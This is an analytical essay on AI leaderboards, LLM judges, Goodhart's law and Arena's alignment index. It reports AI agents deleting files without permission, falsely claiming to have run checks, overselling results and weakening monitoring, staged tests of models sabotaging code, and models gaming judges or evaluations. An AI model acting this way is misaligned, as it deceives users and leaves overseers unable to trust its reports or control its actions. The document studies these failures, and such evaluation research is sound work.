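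Each test also gives a model a single score, so a new method can easily be compared with its rivals in a table. The training data is free as well. SimPO took its prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers rated by GPT-4. A version of GPT-4 also judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, so a method that learned GPT-4's preferences well from such ratings had an advantage on the test.

Once several papers have reported results on the same three tests, the next group of researchers has a reason to use them even if it doubts their value. Otherwise, it would have to rerun all the earlier methods to compare them with its own.

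### Rankings that researchers distrust

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer scientists how they use leaderboards. The participants were five PhD students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. Three worked on natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language models. Two worked on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. Sadeghi recruited them through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts, interviewed each for 30 to 45 minutes, and sorted their remarks into themes.

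Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight participants distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide. One said a ranking "is like a prior to somehow limit my search space". With hundreds of models available, an unreliable list can still save time if the researcher tests a few candidates before choosing one. Seven of the eight knew that developers can tune models to fixed benchmarks, and five mentioned vote manipulation on arena-style leaderboards.

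The three NLP researchers had another reason, which was that reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the strongest models. One researcher called this "a tradition". Another researcher complained of lacking the resources that someone at Google would have, and reviewers in that field sometimes asked why a study hadn't used a larger model. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. This suggests that reviewers' expectations matter more than researchers' belief in the ranking.

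However, the paradox is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, so they could hardly have relied on them. By the paper's count, only six expressed this mixture of distrust and use, and three used rankings to narrow their options. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from other people.

All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes to fixed tests. They gave sensible reasons, such as that the prompts come from real users. But the interviewer had shown them an overview of both types, and some were probably forming an opinion on the spot. The study is far too small to show how common these attitudes are. It is most useful for explaining why an individual researcher might report a number without trusting it.

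### How the operators make money

Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its founders set up a company in April 2025. That September, the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyses a model's performance using feedback from the site's visitors.

The table combines figures from PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025), an announcement by LMArena (2026), Arena's *$100M in eight months* and IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*. The first valuation comes from unnamed sources.

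| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | – |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December) |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | – |

Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. The Next Web reports that customers pay for what they use, and that chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos acknowledges the revenue is not recurring. A large customer could therefore cut its spending quickly.

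LMArena's customers are AI developers and other businesses. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, but did not give their share of its revenue. Sacra, which researches private companies, infers from the rapid growth that most of the early revenue came from a few AI laboratories and large enterprises. If so, LMArena depends heavily on developers whose models it ranks.

The operators say in their defence that their method is public and that visitors, not staff, decide which answers win. In 2025 they described their goal as "a neutral, open, community-driven platform", and in October 2026 they argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. They also have a commercial reason to be fair, because companies would gain little from advertising a rank that everyone believed was for sale.

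Critics point to the source of the money, as TechCrunch does in its headline, and to the unequal private testing that Singh and colleagues documented. But the data from that study end in April 2025, five months before the company sold its first evaluation, so evaluation sales cannot explain the inequality. The study also does not show that a payment ever changed a score.

A customer could also benefit without any favouritism or dishonest scoring. LMArena says developers use its evaluations "to improve their models for production use cases and user preferences". According to The Next Web, Angelopoulos sees his company as competing for the same budgets as Surge AI and Scale AI, which help developers refine their models. LMArena therefore sells information about the same visitor preferences it uses to rank models, and a developer that buys more of this information may rank higher.

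Outsiders can check some of this by recalculating the scores from released votes, but that would not reveal whether the operators had shown some models too often or discarded the wrong votes. A list of paying customers would help, since researchers could then check whether a company's models rise after it starts paying. A rise could have another cause, though, because companies may buy evaluations just when they are investing most in their models. Readers also have few alternatives. According to The Next Web, Yupp, the only other start-up with a similar crowdsourced service, closed in March 2026.

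### Competition as a game

Economists would call this kind of competition a game, because each developer's reward depends on what the others do. Raman and colleagues model it as follows. Developer i divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and creative writing, and receives

uᵢ = average over rivals j of [Σₖ wₖ × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)] − cost of its investment

Here θᵢₖ is developer i's level in skill k, and wₖ is the weight of that skill in the ranking. The function σ converts a difference in level into a chance of winning, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. An equilibrium is a set of investments in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

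In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two skills with equal weight. Each is four times as productive in its speciality as in the other skill. In equilibrium, each invests one unit in its speciality and nothing in the other skill, and wins two thirds of the comparisons in its speciality and one third in the other. Even a small investment in the weak skill would cost about twice as much as it brings in, so neither developer wants to broaden its model.

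Both developers have an overall win rate of 50%, the same as if neither had invested. They tie in the ranking, although each model is clearly better for some users. The investment has made both models better in this example, but θ in the formula can be anything that wins votes. If one of the "skills" is flattery, the developers have the same incentive to spend money on it, and neither gains a lead.

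The weights also let the operators influence what developers build. If the operators doubled the weight of coding, improvements in coding would count for more, and developers would shift investment towards it.

Raman and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. After correcting for noise in the scores, a gap ten points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Some specialities lasted, though, with Google's and Meta's models relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics. These patterns are consistent with the model, but they don't show that the leaderboard caused them, since developers would also fix weak areas if their customers complained.

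Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%. This makes small tricks more rewarding, because a ten-point gain now moves a model past more competitors.

In *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026), Yatong Chen, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt ask whether a ranking still puts the best models first when every developer tunes its model strategically for the test. Hardt had earlier worked with Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner on a possible remedy, which is to give every model the same task-specific tuning before testing it.

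Suppose model A would win 60% of comparisons against a reference model, model B would win 55%, and tuning for the test adds ten percentage points. If only B's developer tunes for the test, B leads 65% to 60%. If the testers then tune both models on the same data, A rises to 70%, while B gains little because it has already been tuned this way. The order is correct again, assuming the tuning helps both models equally.

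This would be difficult on Chatbot Arena because Google and Anthropic would have to let its operators tune models whose weights the companies keep secret. Visitors also vote partly on the final tuning, which is part of the product. If the operators replaced it, they would be ranking models that nobody can use.

### The move to private questions

Another way to reduce gaming is to keep the test datasets private. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats a benchmark's datasets as voters and the models as candidates, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model first. A developer can't train directly on private datasets.

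Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. In September 2026, it added more private test sets to the index "to prevent gaming" and gave them more weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 followed on 28 October. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of its weight.

One of these is FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 programming tasks from the AI coding company Cognition. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, models are graded on whether the person responsible for a software project would accept their change. Such a test is less of a popularity contest, because pleasant prose doesn't help if the change breaks the program.

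IT之家 reports that the gap between the index's leader and the best open model grew from three points to 12 in the new version, and takes this as a sign that open models had owed part of their scores to public questions. That may be true, but Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long practical tasks, and open models might be worse at those. Testers could separate the two explanations by comparing results on public and private questions of the same type and difficulty. The 12-point gap is also measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. The best models already available to download were 26 points behind.

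Private questions don't remove every weakness. To test a closed model, someone has to send the questions to its developer's servers, so the developer could record them. Some tests also depend on an LLM judge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, to decide whether an answer matches the correct one. In earlier experiments, judges with this task accepted a colon or an opening bracket as a solution, and hiding the questions would not have stopped that.

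Somebody also has to write and pay for the questions. ZDNet Korea reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 25.3% on FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which no other model had reached 2%. It later emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the questions and answers. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, so ZDNet Korea goes too far in calling this obvious cheating. But outsiders had no way to check, and they could not have known to ask while the funding was secret.

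## What the scores show about alignment

Hiding the questions can protect a test of mathematics or programming, because the questions have known right answers. Alignment, which means making an AI system behave as people intend, is harder to test. Researchers use the word in two senses. It can mean that a model gives the answers people prefer, or that it is honest, avoids causing harm and stays within its instructions, even when nobody is checking.

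Voters often prefer the better-aligned model, since most people would rather have a true answer than a false one. But votes are a poor guide to alignment when voters can't tell the difference or don't want the truth. For example, someone who has written a poor business plan may vote for the model that praises it. Someone who wants help with a fraud will also vote for the model that provides it.

A developer who tunes a model to please Chatbot Arena's visitors has aligned it with their preferences. If "alignment" means nothing more than that, only false votes, lucky scores and answers that fool a judge count as gaming. The tuning becomes a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the model is honest or safe.

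### How win rates came to stand for good behaviour

This happened often in research on preference tuning. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) looked at papers that reported only or mainly preference benchmarks. The papers' abstracts, including SimPO's, claimed that the new methods improved instruction following or reasoning, made answers more accurate or reduced harm.

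Feuer and colleagues also listed the academic work they drew on and how each study had tested its method. One of the nine studies from 2022 and 2023 relied only on LLM judges for its main-text results, compared with seven of the ten from 2024. The list is not a random sample, and it excludes results in appendices, but the change is large.

Some researchers still classed Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark after 2024. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues), a project on measuring models' values, listed it under "Existing alignment benchmarks for LLMs" beside ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, which use ethical dilemmas labelled by people. Scale AI, by contrast, gave separate awards for safety and user preference in December 2025. According to Liu (2025), in *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*, the "Best Safety Model" was the one that did best under prompts designed to deceive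 it or elicit harmful behaviour. Users' blind votes decided the "People's Favorites Model".

### What the judges of 2024 rewarded

Feuer and colleagues rewrote the instructions for the Arena-Hard-Auto judge to find out what a judge's overall verdict depends on. They told it to compare two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving a verdict, and not to favour longer answers. They used four judges, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly to evaluate answers from models built from Meta's Llama-3-8B.

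Models' overall scores correlated almost perfectly with their style scores (0.999). The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

These figures don't prove that style decided the verdicts. The judge gave all its ratings in one reply, so a good general impression could have raised all of them. The figure for correctness, 0.88, is also high.

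A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of their highest-scoring model, one of which began "What a fantastic idea!", in four ways. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote them in an irritating, sarcastic tone without changing the facts, the model's score fell by 96%. Compressing the answers lowered the score by 63%, and making the wording repetitive lowered it by 8%. Putting a mistake into each answer by hand, for example by changing a condition that always holds into one that never does, reduced the score by only 13%.

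The comparison is a little unfair, since the sarcasm affected every sentence and the mistake affected only one fact. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is also a small model and may have missed many of the mistakes. But a judge's scores measure honesty equally badly whether it misses mistakes or disregards them.

### Three models on tests with known answers

Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 questions. They treated world knowledge as a measure of honesty, instruction following as a measure of helpfulness, and safety tests as a measure of harmlessness. They proposed that one model is better aligned than another if it does better on all three.

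The table shows three versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained on a different set of example answers. The first number in each cell is the score before preference tuning and the second is the score after it.

| Example answers | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
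| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Tulu model did better than the Magpie model on all three measures, both before and after preference tuning. It was therefore better aligned by the researchers' definition, but its win rate was less than a third of the Magpie model's at both stages.

Preference tuning raised all three win rates and more than doubled the Magpie model's. World knowledge fell slightly each time. The changes in instruction following are smaller than the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved clearly only for the Magpie model. The UltraChat model's gain of 0.6 points is doubtful because what appears to be the same tuned model has a safety score of 46.8 in another table in the paper, which would be a loss.

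World knowledge is a weak stand-in for honesty, since a model that has learned the correct answer can still give a different one. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that honesty requires more than knowledge, but argue that a model can't give truthful answers without it. The results also come from small models and a single automatic benchmark, so they don't show how large the mismatch is among today's leading systems.

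### How closely the rankings follow ability

The same paper contains some of the best evidence in favour of Chatbot Arena. Among eight leading models, Arena scores had a correlation of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena-Hard-Auto's correlations were lower, at 0.40 and 0.51. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other, and Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena.

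Feuer and colleagues compared too few models to support the statement in their abstract that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures. They also call the links between preference benchmarks and tests with known answers weak. With only eight models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.68 runs from about −0.05 to 0.94, so the data fit almost anything from no link to a very close one. Leading models are also similar in ability, which lowers any correlation between two tests. Including weak models would probably have made the rankings agree better, because a model that fails most exams also tends to write answers people dislike.

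A high Arena score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model is capable. It is much weaker evidence about safety, since HELM and LiveBench were chosen here to measure general ability, not safety.

### Judging safety directly

Researchers can test the second sense of alignment by putting models in situations that encourage bad behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models this way, using conflicting instructions, simulated tools and conversations in which the pressure builds. Most had consistent weaknesses, and even the best had gaps in particular categories. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the rest.

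If this pattern is real, a single alignment score would make more sense than one might expect. But the behaviour was scored by LLM judges, and although they were checked against human annotations, a judge biased toward a model's manner could raise its scores in every category. The benchmark has a public leaderboard, so anyone could compare its scores with Arena scores for the same models. That would update the 2024 comparison and test behaviour more directly.

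However, checking a judge against people on ordinary answers may not be enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested judges on answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. People labelled more than 6,000 answers from four open-weight models as harmful or harmless. Four specialised safety judges classified answers from this set and did only slightly better than chance on average.

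This finding applies to hard cases, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. That left out plain refusals, such as "I can't help with that", which almost any judge gets right. The four judges are also older and smaller than today's leading models. Even so, the hard cases are the ones that matter in a safety test.

The errors also distort comparisons between attacks. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker samples up to 10,000 answers to a request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. With that many attempts, the attacker is likely to find a harmless answer that the judge misclassifies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. If an attack has a reported success rate of 80% and people confirm a quarter of the flagged answers,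 the corrected rate is 20%. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Using several judges can protect against a text written to fool one particular judge, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. The study also cites research in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' safety preferences by up to 98%, so tone can affect a safety score as well as a win rate.

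### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways in which relying on a measure can break its connection to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together. The leaderboard cases fit the categories only roughly, but they still help to show which remedies could work.

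In regressional Goodhart, the measure M is the goal G plus random error:

M = G + error

Choosing the model with the highest score tends to select for a large measurement error as well as for the quality the score is meant to measure, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The closest case on Chatbot Arena is a company that tests many variants privately and publishes only the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck.

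Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Leaderboards are a loose fit for two reasons. New votes remove the error due to luck, though not the gap between what visitors like and what is good, and companies choose how many variants to test. If companies exploit the error to win a reward, the case belongs with what the paper calls "cobra effects", after a story that officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

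Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure M works in ordinary cases but fails in unusual ones. In one of the paper's simple models, the goal equals M + x when M is below a threshold and M + y when M is above it. Someone who has seen only cases below the threshold cannot know y. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change is sudden.

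The null model mostly fits this description. LLM judges' ratings agreed with people's on ordinary answers, and a forged template is nothing like an ordinary answer. But the definition refers to extreme values of the measure, and the null model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto was about the same as the best real model's, so a search for impossibly high scores would have missed it. The model that began answering "Solution" during training is a purer example, because nobody designed that answer to fool the judge.

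In causal Goodhart, someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by that reward then favors longer answers that are no better.

Padding an answer to win votes fits the term well. Adding numbered steps to a recipe may not, because the steps can improve the answer as well as its score. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions, such as training or instructing a model to write more. A company that only chooses its wordiest variant is selecting, which counts as regressional or extremal.

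Adversarial Goodhart involves people whose aims differ from those of the people who rely on the measure. False votes are the clearest case. Meta's experimental Maverick is harder to classify because Meta and the leaderboard's operators both wanted a model that visitors liked. Their aims arguably diverged only when Meta used the score to advertise a different model.

Most of the evidence on deliberate manipulation comes from stress tests, such as the null-model and vote-rigging studies. These tests are good reasons to fix the benchmarks, but they don't show that fraud is common or that most published scores are false.

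### When a judge supplies the training reward

A flaw in a benchmark misleads people who read the scores, and it can also change the model if developers use the same kind of judge in training.

A developer who games a leaderboard has to find a loophole and decide to use it. Reinforcement learning requires neither step, because it strengthens any trick that the model happens to produce and the judge scores highly. Users then get a model that has learned the trick, even if the developers never noticed it.

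Feuer and colleagues came close to this arrangement in their preference tuning. They trained models on GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback, then used another version of GPT-4 to judge them on Arena-Hard-Auto. Win rates rose in every case while world knowledge fell.

How much damage this does depends on how often a judge makes very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of errors.

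Suppose a judge's score is an answer's quality plus an error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average is then typically two points better than average, so choosing by score still helps. Now suppose that one answer in 100,000 is worthless but gets an enormous score, as the forged template did. Someone who uses this judge to compare ten answers will almost never see one. A training run that uses the same judge, with the same average accuracy, to score a million answers will encounter about ten and give them the highest rewards.

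*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out the further danger of a model manipulating its judge on purpose, because the models of 2022 weren't capable of it, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable models. Arena now argues that fixed tests stop working once models recognise that they are being evaluated, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*. Arena has an interest in saying this because it sells an alternative to fixed tests, but if Arena is right, the 2022 paper's reason for leaving out deliberate manipulation no longer holds.

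Human votes can also serve as rewards. Arena (2026) described tuning FLUX.2-dev, an image-generation model, on five million votes from visitors to its site. Arena combined these votes with rewards based on a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A rubric can keep a model from earning all of its reward by appealing to popular taste, if the grader can tell whether an image meets the criteria.

Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose over time. Existing voters became harsher, and newcomers in 2024 started out harsher than those in 2023. A developer who trains on old and new labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" is therefore mixing two standards. Correcting for drift estimated from votes on other unchanged models reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Plain comparisons between two answers, which most preference tuning uses, seem much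 less affected.

### Arena's alignment index

On 8 October 2026, the operators of Chatbot Arena introduced the Arena Alignment Index, a ranking meant to measure the second sense of alignment. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) did real work for users. Arena placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reported that alignment is improving from one generation to the next. But even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never performed.

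According to Cadena 3, the problems the index covers include unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", in which an agent claims to have finished work it did not do. These problems bear much more directly on honesty and obedience than a vote for the nicer answer does.

The index also gives some indication of how far the two senses diverge. OpenAI models led its preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. In late November, Google models held the top three places in Arena's text ranking, and no OpenAI model was in the top five. The contrast is only suggestive, because the rankings cover different tasks and weeks, and the newest Google models may not have been among the 27.

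Arena had already built a separate leaderboard for agents, whose original method shows why user approval is not enough. For each session, the platform picks the main model at random, and it calculates a model's effect as

effect of model A = average result with A − average result across all models

If users approve 70% of tasks with model A and the average for all models is 62%, model A's effect is eight percentage points. The leaderboard averaged such effects across five signals. Three depended on the user: clicks on an approve button, praise in the conversation, and acceptance of a correction. The other two counted technical failures, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.

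A user who believes a false claim of success will click "approve" and may well thank the agent, so those three signals can reward undetected dishonesty. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents incomplete work as finished although it could have admitted the work was incomplete, and considers this rarer than leaving something out. The index is useful if it catches bluffs that users miss, but if it relied on users' complaints, it would have the same weakness as votes from people who can't check an answer.

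Logs can settle whether an agent deleted a file or ran the tests it claims to have run. Deciding whether the user had given permission is harder, because permission may depend on a vague remark made an hour earlier. An LLM judge making that decision has to read text the agent wrote, including the agent's own account of what it did. A confident account could sway the judge, much as confident prose sways judges in chatbot benchmarks, and in principle an agent could plant instructions in it.

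Random assignment gives Arena an advantage over some similar research, assuming the index uses these sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe "overselling" of results in 1.8% of real coding sessions, and agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. But each model in that study worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so one model might look dishonest simply because people gave it harder work. The paper therefore warns against comparing models.

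Chance remains a problem because serious failures are rare. If the 90,000 sessions were divided evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A measured failure rate of 1.8% would then have a margin of error of about 0.45 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish that model from one at 2.3%. A failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would probably not appear for most models.

Some of the most serious failures may occur in situations that ordinary users seldom create, so researchers have to stage them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in high-stakes situations. Staged tests are less reliable if models can recognise them, which is a good reason to use both staged tests and evidence from ordinary use.

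The index also has to separate dishonesty from error. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that people use "misalignment" for everything from accidental falsehoods to deliberate evasion of rules. An agent that wrongly reports passing a test may have misread the output or may have ignored a failure it saw. Both harm the user, but a more capable model should misread less often and will not necessarily be more honest. An index that counts both together could therefore improve between model generations just because the models make fewer mistakes.

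Companies could also privately test several variants in agent sessions, since Arena's rules for choosing which models users see cover those sessions as well as battles. If companies learn their variants' index scores, they could release the one that happened to score best. Luck would affect these scores more than those on the main leaderboard, because each would depend on only a few dozen failures.

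Once companies advertise their position, they will also have a reason to look for easy ways to improve it. An agent that asks permission before every step would never take an unauthorised action, but it would be tiresome to use. One that writes "this should work" instead of "I tested this" would make fewer false claims, but the testing would still not be done. Arena could discourage both tactics by publishing how much work each agent completes and how often it interrupts the user, alongside its failure rates.
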